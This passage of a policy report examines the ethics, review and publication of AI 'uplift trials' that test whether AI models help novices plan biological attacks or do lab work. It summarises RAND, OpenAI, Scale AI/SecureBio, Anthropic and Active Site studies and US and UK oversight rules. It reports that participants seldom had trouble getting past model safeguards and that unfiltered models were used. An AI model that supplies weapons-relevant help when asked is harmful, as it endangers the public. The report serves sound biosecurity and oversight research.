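Even a federally funded trial may not need full review if it consists of what the Common Rule calls a benign behavioral intervention. Such an intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect on the subjects. Researchers must also have no reason to think the subjects will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different noise conditions.

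The subjects must be adults who agree in advance, and the data must come from their spoken or written responses or from recordings. The study must also meet one of three conditions on privacy:

- The researchers record the data in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone.
- Disclosing the responses would not reasonably put people at risk of legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation.
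- An IRB carries out a limited review of the privacy arrangements.

A study that misleads people about its purpose loses the exemption unless they agreed beforehand to be misled.

The exemption fits a study well if volunteers spend an afternoon writing a plan for growing harmless cells, but not if they spend several weeks at a laboratory bench. A study that asks them to write a plan for an attack is harder to classify, because some would find the exercise upsetting and a leaked log with a name on it could cost someone a job. Not recording names would address the risk to jobs but not the distress.

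All these conditions concern the volunteers. Suppose anonymous adults spend two hours using a model without safety filters to plan the release of a pathogen, and none of them minds. The study might well be exempt, although its chat logs could be far more dangerous to the public than anything produced by a month of growing harmless cells. Anonymity helps the study qualify, but it would also make it harder to find out who had copied a log.

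### The rule on long-range effects

When a board weighs a trial's risks against the importance of the knowledge, it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. In PRIM&R's *AI and the "downstream" risks of research* (2022), Elisa Hurley, then executive director of the research ethics association, notes that the promise of the knowledge therefore counts in a study's favour, while careless or unscrupulous uses of it are left out.

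To see how this affects an uplift trial, suppose researchers with a federal grant want to know whether an AI system helps novices grow a harmless virus. Some of the steps are the same for a dangerous virus. Under an open publication plan, the researchers would post every chat log so that other scientists could check their work. Under a restricted plan, they would publish the design and the number of successes, and only approved researchers could read the logs. The board scores both plans in the same made-up units:

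| | Open plan | Restricted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the knowledge | 10 | 9 |
| Risk to volunteers | 1 | 1 |
| Risk that someone misuses the results | 4 | 0.5 |
| Balance if the board ignores misuse | 9 | 8 |
| Balance if the board counts misuse | 5 | 7.5 |

Ignoring misuse makes both plans look better than they are, and here it also reverses their ranking. Open logs raise the score for knowledge because they help honest scientists, but the help they give to people who would misuse them is not counted.

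A similar problem arises if a badly designed trial wrongly suggests that a system is harmless, because the developer might then weaken its safeguards. The Common Rule gives effects on public policy as an example of the long-range effects that boards should not count as risks, so a board following the text could not count this effect either. The board could still object that a trial likely to mislead produces less important knowledge.

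A commenter on PRIM&R's follow-up post took that approach much further, arguing that boards already have to judge the importance of the knowledge a study would produce, and that this importance can be negative if the study would foreseeably lead to people being harmed. On this reading, the board could lower the open plan's first score. This strains the text of the rule, because it counts harm as a negative benefit when the rule excludes that same harm as a risk. But it treats good and bad uses of knowledge alike.

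The exclusion also doesn't apply to every danger to outsiders. If a volunteer carries an infection home, or passes on the password to an unfiltered model, the harm comes from running the study, not from applying its findings. The main approval criteria refer to risks "to subjects", so they don't clearly cover other people. Elsewhere, the rule does require prompt reporting of unanticipated problems involving risks to "subjects or others". A board would therefore hear about a leaked password afterwards, but it would have had no clear duty to ask beforehand who could copy it.

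### Why boards leave misuse out

Hurley gives two reasons why research oversight has tolerated the risk that someone will misuse findings. One is academic freedom, which lets scientists ask the questions they want. The other is an assumption that peer review will weed out useless research and bad science. Peer review offers little protection against misuse of uplift trials, since a well-designed trial with an accurate result may be the most useful to a wrongdoer.

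Letting boards reject studies because of their effects on society also carries a political risk, because some would reject studies whose conclusions they disliked. The commenter who wanted boards to count negative importance recalled a discussion at a PRIM&R meeting that made clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful.

Boards may also lack expertise. Five people who mostly review medical and psychological studies are poorly placed to judge whether a published protocol would help a terrorist. At the OHRP workshop, Eric Mah of the University of California, San Diego, warned of "mission creep" for boards that are already overworked. Michael Pencina of Duke University argued that the risks and benefits to individuals should define a board's authority.

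Hurley nevertheless thinks the exclusion may need to change. Publicly funded researchers use taxpayers' money and goodwill on the understanding that their work will serve the public. She thinks asking them to take some responsibility for how others use that work is compatible with academic freedom.

Her argument is especially strong for uplift trials. Misuse is a remote side effect of most research, but here researchers study it directly and choose each task for its connection with it. A board doesn't need a view on public policy to see that a working protocol might help the wrong person. The worry about expertise remains, but it is a reason for a separate review by specialists rather than another job for IRBs.

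Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Hurley suggests as a possible model, is separate in this way. It requires AI researchers to consider and address possible harms to society as a condition of funding. The requirement works because Stanford can withhold the money, whereas a company that funds its own trial would have to impose the condition on itself.

### The dangers, and who could reduce them

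Outsider risk is the risk a study poses to people who are neither participants nor staff. The table lists the main outsider risks in uplift trials, the safeguards against each, and the people best placed to require those safeguards.

| Danger | Safeguards | Who could require them |
|---|---|---|
| A culture escapes or infects someone outside the study | Harmless organisms, containment, training | Biosafety committee |
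| A volunteer leaves with a skill that is useful for harm | Screening, harmless proxy tasks | Funder or advisory board, with the IRB checking that screening is fair |
| A chat log contains instructions that work | Restricted access, secure storage | Research institution, advisory board |
| Someone copies or shares access to a model without safety filters | Monitored accounts that expire | AI developer, funder |
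| A published report helps wrongdoers | Review before publication, withheld detail | Advisory board, funder, journal, government |

Biosafety committees, which review the biological hazards of laboratory work, are well established but have a narrow remit. The current NIH guidelines apply to NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (roughly, DNA and RNA that someone has recombined or made). A trial in which volunteers grow ordinary harmless cells may not need a committee's approval under these guidelines.

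NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a broader policy. It would cover research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves disease-causing organisms, genetically modified cells or toxins, among other hazards. An institution that receives any NIH funding would have to apply the policy to all such research, including privately funded work. Institutions would also have to report any release that could endanger the community, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026). The agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

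Compliance would still be voluntary for an independent laboratory without NIH funding. Even a committee with the wider remit would have no obvious reason to ask who can read the chat logs, because the logs are not a biological hazard.

The danger from volunteers is easy to exaggerate. If one adult in 10,000 would use a newly learned skill to hurt people, a trial of 150 randomly chosen adults would have about a 1.5% chance of including at least one. Volunteers aren't a random sample, though, and an advertisement for a study of AI and biological weapons could attract people who want to do harm. Researchers can instead advertise a study of laboratory skills, check applicants' identities and references, and explain the full purpose before asking for consent. With a harmless proxy task, the added danger is smaller still, because the same person could take a laboratory course. The IRB should make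 sure that screening doesn't exclude people for old or irrelevant offences.

Chat logs need more protection than the Common Rule's privacy provisions offer, because those provisions are meant to protect the volunteers. Removing names from a log doesn't make its instructions less useful to someone planning harm. Researchers should decide in advance who may read the full logs and where to store them. Deleting the logs after the analysis would prevent anyone from investigating a suspicious result. It seems better to keep one copy under tight control and let outside researchers examine it on the premises.

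The developer mostly controls access to an unfiltered model. It can keep the model on its own servers and give volunteers accounts that stop working at the end of each session. These controls matter more when the model is unreleased, because the volunteers may be the first people outside the company to use it without filters. A leak from the trial adds little danger if anyone can already download a similar model with its filters removed. Neither the Common Rule nor the biosafety guidelines gives a reviewer clear authority over access to the model, so a funder or university would have to write that authority into its agreement with the developer.

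A small advisory board of outside specialists in biosecurity, computer security or fraud, depending on the task, could cover what the other reviewers miss. Its members would read the plan before recruitment begins and the report before it is published. No general US rule requires such a board for an uplift trial, so its authority has to come from the contract. A board that can only give advice is of limited use when the sponsor is waiting for the result to launch a product.

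### US policy on dangerous biological research

Hurley noted that federal oversight of dual-use research of concern was one exception to the general neglect of downstream harm. This is research with a legitimate purpose that someone could easily misapply to do harm. The government has since replaced the oversight policy. An executive order of May 2025 called for an end to dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) records that the administration released the new policy on 28 July 2026.

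The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research could cause significant harm to society and seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one. If a project might meet these conditions, the researchers and a review group at their institution must write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for avoiding the prohibited work. An independent federal panel then makes a recommendation to the funding agency.

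Few uplift trials would come under these rules. Trials in which volunteers grow harmless cells fall outside them because the work does not make a biological agent more dangerous. Written trials fall outside them because the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this as an attempt to separate high-risk biology from purely technological studies. The White House's science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

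As a result, federal reviewers would examine a proposal to build a more transmissible virus from a computer-generated design, but they need not examine a trial in which novices use an AI system to write such a design. The trial is much less dangerous because nobody makes anything, though its logs could still be a serious information hazard. The policy's definition of harm to society includes information hazards, but it applies only to research already within the policy's scope.

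Private laboratories have more freedom. The policy "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent oversight if they do the kinds of research it describes. Under the policy, failing to do so might affect their eligibility for future federal funding and contracts. An interagency group will explore further measures for privately funded work.

Much of the new system does not exist yet. Counting from the policy's date of 20 July 2026, agencies have until 18 October to establish the independent panel and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review groups. Meanwhile, an earlier suspension of federally funded research that might qualify as dangerous remains in force.

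The definitions may also change in practice. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to understand. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, urges agencies to adopt a transparent procedure with defined criteria. Clearer criteria would help biologists, but the policy still wouldn't cover trials on hacking or fraud because it applies only to the life sciences.

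### The British approach

The United Kingdom has no general equivalent of the Common Rule. Legislation requires ethics review for some research, such as clinical trials of medicines, and universities and funders require it for much of the rest. A company running its own written trial in London would probably have about as much freedom as one in California.

The difference is clearer for publicly funded work. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, asks applicants to consider misuse directly. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026, requires them to analyse the risks and benefits while the project is still a concept and make sure the expected benefits significantly outweigh the risks. Where feasible, they must also first consider lower-risk ways of answering the question, a requirement close to the necessity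 argument for exposing volunteers to risk. The statement also counts the benefits society would lose if nobody did the research.

UKRI's reviewers and funding panels consider the risk of misuse alongside the project's value, so they don't face the imbalance Hurley describes. UKRI can seek more expert advice, require a formal risk assessment, or make a grant conditional on review by a local safety committee. Grant holders must report any significant increase in the risk of misuse during the project.

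UKRI's statement would probably cover a biological uplift trial with an unfiltered model. Its examples of risky research include using AI in work relevant to pathogens or toxins, and giving unrestricted access to technologies that may enable such work. However, UKRI only encourages researchers to seek independent advice and oversight before they start, and the statement doesn't apply to privately funded trials or to trials outside biology.

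Some protection has to come from outside research, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. UKRI's page *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* directs researchers to government guidance on this screening. Screening helps whether a wrongdoer learned a technique in a trial, from a leaked log or from a textbook, because that person may still need to buy the DNA. According to Nextgov, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed a June 2026 open letter calling on US lawmakers to make such screening mandatory.

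### Deciding what to publish

Journals and conferences usually see a trial only after it has finished, and they ask mainly about the volunteers. Medical journals generally expect authors to state whether an ethics committee approved the study. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has in recent years used a checklist with questions on ethics approval and safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Jessica Vitak of the University of Maryland said at the OHRP workshop that some machine learning conferences have required authors to describe the possible downstream consequences of their work, but that many don't know how.

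Security requirements are mostly weaker. The new US policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts on potential gain-of-function research. UKRI requires the researchers it funds to consider national and biological security before they share their findings. Neither applies to an AI developer that posts a report of its own trial on its website.

The researchers and their advisory board should therefore agree on a publication plan before they have any results. They can normally publish the design and the success counts, but usually not working prompts or full chat logs. The hardest item to decide on is a list of the steps at which the AI system helped most. The developer needs it to improve the safeguards, but a wrongdoer could use it as a guide, so it should go to the developer and the relevant government body but not into the public report.

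Withholding details can't remove all the danger, because the main result still shows wrongdoers which system to use. Researchers could leave out the system's name, but then customers and most governments couldn't act on the finding. Delaying publication is often better. Computer security researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before they announce it, and AI developers could similarly get time to strengthen their safeguards. The delay needs an end date, or a developer could prevent publication by never finishing the repairs.

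Outside reviewers can check material that the public shouldn't see. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio describes its review, which is included in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, as the first external review of its kind. Such reviews are more convincing if the reviewers are allowed to publish their disagreements without the company's approval.

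Withholding results out of caution can also mislead everyone else. If four of ten equally good trials find substantial uplift and researchers publish only the other six, readers will reasonably conclude that AI systems give novices little help. To prevent this, researchers should eventually disclose that each trial took place and what it found overall, even when the details are too dangerous to release.

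## Studies with written and computer tasks

Most published uplift trials have asked people to write plans, answer questions or solve problems at a computer. Participants in these trials don't handle chemicals or live organisms, so the risk of physical injury is close to zero. The documents they produce may still be dangerous. A good written plan also doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

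### The first trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first trials, which RAND ran with AI systems from the summer of 2023. Fifteen teams of three researchers played attackers planning to use a biological weapon. The main comparison was between four teams that had only the internet and eight that also had one of two AI systems. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a complete plan for one of four scenarios.

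Experts then scored every plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two:

viability = √(B × O)

This formula gives a plan a lower score than an ordinary average would if one of its two parts is weak. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37 rather than 2.88.

Teams with an AI system averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that AI systems of the time could not help with planning a biological attack. Four control teams were too few to support that conclusion, especially as the researchers thought differences between the teams' members probably affected the scores much more than access to AI did. One of the two systems also refused many detailed questions, so its result reflects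 its safety filters as well as its knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger study, in which 100 participants worked alone in sessions of up to five hours. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The biologists used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so the biologists' larger gain may have come from the lack of refusals rather than their expertise.

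OpenAI gave a fairly full account of how it treated participants. All of them were US citizens or permanent residents, passed a criminal background check, received training on research that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and signed a confidentiality agreement. The biologists worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones. Participants gave informed consent through the IRB process of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm whose specialists also designed the tasks and graded the answers. A board outside the firm would have been more clearly independent, although university boards also review their own colleagues' work.

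The sample was small partly for ethical reasons. Each repetition of such a study exposes a new group of people to information about biological threats, and OpenAI wanted to expose as few people as the research allowed. As a result, the study could detect only very large effects. Adding participants also puts outsiders at risk, whereas in an ordinary drug trial the added participants bear most of the extra risk themselves. Researchers can reduce the risk of a larger sample by making each task less hazardous. OpenAI did this to some extent by basing its five tasks on different organisms and processes, so that the answers would not add up to instructions for any one weapon.

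Vaccaro and colleagues report that in Meta's test, also from 2024, 62 internal volunteers attempted a cybersecurity challenge with and without an AI system, and that Meta found no significant difference. Because the same people worked in both conditions, the result couldn't have been distorted by a difference in skill between two groups, though it could have been distorted by practice. Employees may find it hard to refuse a request to take part when it comes from their employer.

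### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, produced a much longer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments and did all their work on a computer, which is what "in silico" means.

The study had two groups. Ten people with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They had AI for every other task, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 people had a background in science or engineering and could program. They worked on longer coding and design problems, usually one each, with or without AI.

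Participants in the AI condition could use several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. Participants in the control condition used web search with AI summaries turned off. The table lists the eight task sets, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task set | Type of task | Time limit per task | Average score |
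|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all the correct statements about problems in virology | 1.5 hours | 0.277 with AI, 0.051 without |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Select all the correct statements about work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 0.413 with AI, 0.104 without |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Select all the correct statements about basic laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 0.253 with AI, lower without |
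| LAB-Bench | Multiple-choice questions on practical biology research | 1.5 hours | 0.422 with AI, lower without |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions at the limits of expert knowledge | 4 hours | 0.278 with AI, lower without |
| World Class Biology | Short answers to research questions in several parts | 6 hours | Higher with AI |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Three coding tasks | 5 hours | Higher with AI, but zero in both conditions on one task |
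| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in six parts | 13 hours | 0.534 with AI, 0.582 without |

The 13 hours were working time. Participants stopped the clock for breaks, and they could finish early if they were making no progress.

Zhang and colleagues state that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. A 5% chance of a correct answer corresponds to odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is a probability of about 18%. This fits the reported rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. These accuracies give an uplift ratio U of roughly 3.4, which is still a large effect, although participants with AI got most questions wrong.

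U is higher for the virology test (5.4) than for the pathogen test (4.0), although the gain in percentage points was smaller (23, compared with 31).

Four of the task sets had scores from experts working without AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, including the virology test, where experts scored 0.222. This comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30. The result suggests that a novice with plenty of time and an AI system can match a hurried expert at answering questions, but it doesn't show that the novice has acquired the expert's judgement.

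AI gave an advantage on every task set except Long-Form Virology. Everyone working on that set received the published paper the problem was based on, so AI couldn't help them by finding it. The instructions also accidentally left out a required part of one answer, so the graders had to drop the criteria for that part.

### What the volunteers added

The AI systems often did better alone than with a novice using them. On the molecular biology test, the best system scored 0.492 by itself, almost twice the average of the novices who had AI. Zhang and colleagues think many participants relied on the systems too little. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 0.278, above the best system's 0.211.

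These results support the necessity argument for using volunteers, because the system's own score would have overestimated novices' performance on the first test and underestimated it on the second. The argument would weaken if researchers learned which kinds of task lead to overestimates and which lead to underestimates.

The participants may not have been typical novices. Some had experience testing AI models, which would probably make AI look more useful than it is to most beginners. One person in the control condition mentioned past laboratory work, which would have the opposite effect. The AI systems were also out of date when Zhang and colleagues published the study in February 2026. Anthropic, for example, had released Claude Opus 4.5 three months earlier.

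### How easily participants got sensitive information

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards. The figure comes from an AI model that read participants' written comments and marked any that described trouble with refusals. The questions they were answering asked about frustrating or unhelpful answers but didn't mention safeguards. A participant who didn't mention refusals may have got round one easily, never met one, or met one and not thought it worth reporting.

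The unit of measurement is also unclear. All the percentages in this part of the analysis correspond to whole numbers out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the unit is probably something other than a person, such as one person's work on one task set.

The figure is still reasonable evidence that refusals seldom stopped participants from working. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. Their data don't establish this, because many of the questions were ordinary biology that a model has little reason to refuse. The researchers also tested four models on Long-Form Virology without human users, and two refused most or all of the prompts. A better test would record every refusal in the chat logs and check whether the participant later got the same information from another model.

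The study also raises the possibility of replacing refusals with plausible but misleading answers. A wrong answer may waste the time of a determined user who would look elsewhere after a refusal. But misleading answers could also harm honest biologists and students, and an uplift trial that included none of them would measure only the benefit.

### Review and consent in the Scale AI study

According to the study's short ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues told participants to keep personal information out of their notes, had them agree not to share the questions, and relied on them to make an honest effort. The statement does not name a review board or describe a consent process. In a separate impact statement, which concerns the public rather than the participants, they defend publishing the results on the grounds that hiding them would leave governments and biosecurity specialists unprepared.

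Several of the researchers were at Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, whose boards may still have reviewed the study. The Common Rule probably didn't require a review if Scale AI paid for the study itself. Readers can't tell whether any board reviewed it, and one sentence in the paper would have made that clear.

The omission matters more because most of those who did the written tasks were the company's in-person staff. Staff may feel less free than strangers to decline a study or leave it halfway, so it would help to know what they were told about withdrawing. Participants with written tasks earned $28 an hour, and those with coding tasks earned $50. Zhang and colleagues mention the staff's hourly pay, without bonuses for good results, as a reason to trust that they didn't cheat. That is sensible, but hourly pay also gave them less reason to persist than a real attacker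 would have.

The published appendix also creates a privacy problem. It lists the educational background of each of the ten people in the smaller group, and colleagues could probably recognise some of them even without names. Other researchers would have learned nearly as much from a summary of the group's qualifications. Review boards are good at finding minor, avoidable risks like this one.

### What companies disclose about their own trials

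AI developers usually describe their trials in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Vaccaro and colleagues' review covers Anthropic's documents up to the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, as well as two trials by Meta. The table below gives the review's details of the trials not yet described in this section.

| Document | Task | Number of participants | Comparison | Result |
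|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet card (2025) | Draft a plan to acquire bioweapons | Not given | Separate groups | U = 2.1, significant |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (March 2025) | Answer questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 30, in groups of 10 | Separate groups | Not significant |
| Anthropic, safeguards report (May 2025) | Acquire an infectious virus | 24, in groups of 8 | Separate groups | Not significant |
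| Anthropic, Claude 4 card (May 2025) | Draft a plan to acquire bioweapons | Not given | Separate groups | U = 2.5 for Opus 4, significant; 1.7 for Sonnet 4, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 card (November 2025) | Reconstruct a virus | Not given | Not given | U = 1.97 for Opus 4.5; 1.82 for Opus 4 |
| Meta | Plan a chemical or biological attack | Not given | Separate groups | Not significant |

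The two virus tasks were presumably exercises on paper, but their labels don't make that clear. Vaccaro and colleagues did not record ethics review or consent terms for any trial, so their table doesn't show whether the companies obtained either. The table gives the participants' relationship to the company only for Meta's cybersecurity test.

The missing sample sizes matter because the trials have affected important decisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's findings on bioweapons acquisition contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. This use of the findings adds to the trial's social value, but outsiders can't judge how much weight they deserved without knowing how many people took part. A ratio of 2.5 from eight people per group would be much less reliable than the same ratio from eighty per group.

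In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about the Claude 4 trial. They think such tests can be very informative, but less so if other people can't examine the methods. Their paper proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities. It is mainly about benchmarks, and its checklist has no item on ethics review or consent, so a company could meet every requirement without mentioning either.

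The standard's appendix on uplift trials comes closer. McCaslin and colleagues recommend sending the study plan to an IRB and consulting a board of expert advisers. They also want researchers to report how they recruited participants, what they meant by "novice", and what size of effect the trial could detect. They note that the field has no reporting standard for uplift trials and suggest borrowing from medicine. Clinical trial protocols that follow SPIRIT, one of the guidelines they list, should describe the arrangements for ethics approval and consent.

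Companies sometimes recruit their own employees as participants, which can be a sensible security precaution when the model is unreleased. However, McCaslin and colleagues warn that these employees may have more technical skill than many of the people whose misuse is the concern. Employees may also know each other and share answers, which would obscure the difference between the two arms.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details of these trials secret, but not the basic facts about participants. Nobody could misuse the information that forty outside volunteers took part, that a named board approved the study, or that participants could leave without losing pay. OpenAI published most of this in 2024 while keeping its full list of tasks private. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including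 that body's statement in the published report.

### Written plans as hazards

The RAND and OpenAI studies differed in how complete the written work had to be. Mouton and colleagues asked each team for a full plan, which let them see whether its parts fitted together. This also produced fifteen documents describing complete attacks. OpenAI's separate tasks avoided that danger, but they couldn't show whether anyone could combine the steps into a workable plan.

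OpenAI's approach seems better for most purposes. If a sponsor wants to know whether AI helps people find and understand difficult information, unconnected tasks are enough. A full plan is necessary only to test coordination, such as whether a team can choose biological and practical methods that suit each other. Even then, researchers could use a harmless project with a similar structure. Planning the covert delivery of an inert powder would still be sensitive, but less so than planning the release of a pathogen.

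None of the plans in RAND's study scored in the range that the experts called satisfactory, and Mouton and colleagues kept all the work on a protected network. But researchers have to choose their precautions before they know how good the plans will be, and a trial of a more capable system could produce better plans.

The control arm's documents should be under the same restrictions as the AI arm's. In the RAND study, teams without AI wrote slightly better plans on average. An extra team of people with a lot of experience of AI models scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success on the biology mainly to careful reading of published papers. Fewer experts scored that team's plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

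What volunteers write down is probably more dangerous than what they remember. In sample comments from the Scale AI study, some participants who used AI said they found answers without learning much of the underlying biology. If that is typical, scores may overstate how much dangerous knowledge participants leave with. The study didn't retest participants later, so this is only a guess.

### From a good plan to a real ability

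RAND's experts judged plans that nobody tried to carry out. Mouton and colleagues expected the practical work to be harder than the planning. They cite a database covering fifty years of terrorism, in which only 36 of 209,706 attacks involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Because biological attacks are nevertheless rare, it also inferred that laboratory access and practical expertise are more likely to be the main obstacles. The rarity of attacks may also reflect how few people want to carry them out, so neither the database nor OpenAI's observation shows how much AI would help someone who did.

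Many of the specialists McCaslin and colleagues interviewed strongly doubted that paper exercises are a good substitute for real threats. Written trials can understate how much an AI system helps as well as exaggerate it. A system might add little to a plan but be very useful when a laboratory culture dies and the novice needs to know why. A negative result in a written trial therefore doesn't rule out practical help, though it makes a large effect less likely if the task required the same knowledge as the practical work.

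Participants' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In the Scale AI study, people who reported being 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. Participants in a written task get no sign that they have made a mistake. In a laboratory, the cells would often fail to grow after a mistake, and the novice would have to work out what went wrong.

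## Trials in a working biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, trying to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. About half had AI systems to help. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, the largest published uplift trial to use a real laboratory. The volunteers had to use real equipment and reagents without anyone to show them how, which is the main ethical difficulty with such trials.

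### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. Volunteers had to be adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm, and the two arms worked in separate spaces.

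The control arm could use search engines, videos, online textbooks and scientific databases. Volunteers could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and all the AI tools they knew of. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 once it came out in August. These models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters for dangerous requests and answers, but their training may still have led them to refuse some requests. Volunteers could use the models for the study only during sessions and on the study's devices, so the trial didn't give anyone unfiltered access at home.

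The volunteers worked alone towards a stated goal, with no instructions for reaching it. In the cell culture task, for example, they had to keep cells alive through three transfers to fresh containers without being told which liquids to use. They chose materials from an inventory that included items they didn't need, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial because together they represent the main steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

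| Task | Goal | Success in AI arm | Success in control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Measure tiny volumes of dye accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | Keep human kidney cells alive through three transfers | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | Join DNA fragments into two specified rings of DNA, called plasmids | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | Get human cells to produce enough of a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
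| RNA quantification | Measure the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | | 5.2% | 6.6% |

### What the trial found

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm succeeded (P = 0.759). The trial therefore provided no evidence that AI helped novices complete all three, but so few people in either arm did so that it couldn't rule out a moderate benefit.

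The clearest hint of uplift was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The test was only for a benefit, and one that also allowed for AI lowering success would have given weaker evidence. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because access to AI may have affected who kept attending, which would make the two groups less comparable.

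Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model accounted for differences in task difficulty and volunteer skill, and it assumed that the effects of AI on the tasks were related. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%.

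Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. The interval is also wide. At its upper end, a novice with a 10% chance of success without AI would have a 26% chance with it, which would be a substantial effect. They reasonably conclude that the average effect was probably modest, but they can't say it was negligible.

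The AI arm also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The steps are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A few unusually able people in one arm would raise its numbers at every step they reached.

### Harmless materials

The trial's first protection was its choice of materials. The volunteers produced adeno-associated virus (AAV), which causes no known disease and cannot multiply by itself. They used a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and the RNA they measured was synthetic and non-hazardous. The human kidney cells belonged to Risk Group 2, which covers biological materials that may cause disease, but rarely serious disease. Laboratories generally take the precautions for this group when handling human cells, in case the cells carry a virus. Hong and colleagues' cells had tested negative for human pathogens.

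These choices protect volunteers and their families from infection and ensure that nobody can take a dangerous organism home. However, a pathogen test detects only the pathogens it is designed to detect, and volunteers working with harmless biological material can still have laboratory accidents such as burns, cuts and chemical splashes.

Materials that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For instance, many DNA purification kits contain guanidine salts, which can release toxic gas on contact with bleach, a common disinfectant for cell cultures. An expert would know to keep them apart, but a novice cleaning up after two tasks might not. Researchers therefore have to check the whole inventory for dangerous combinations, including ones that no sensible protocol would call for.

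### Keeping the tasks separate

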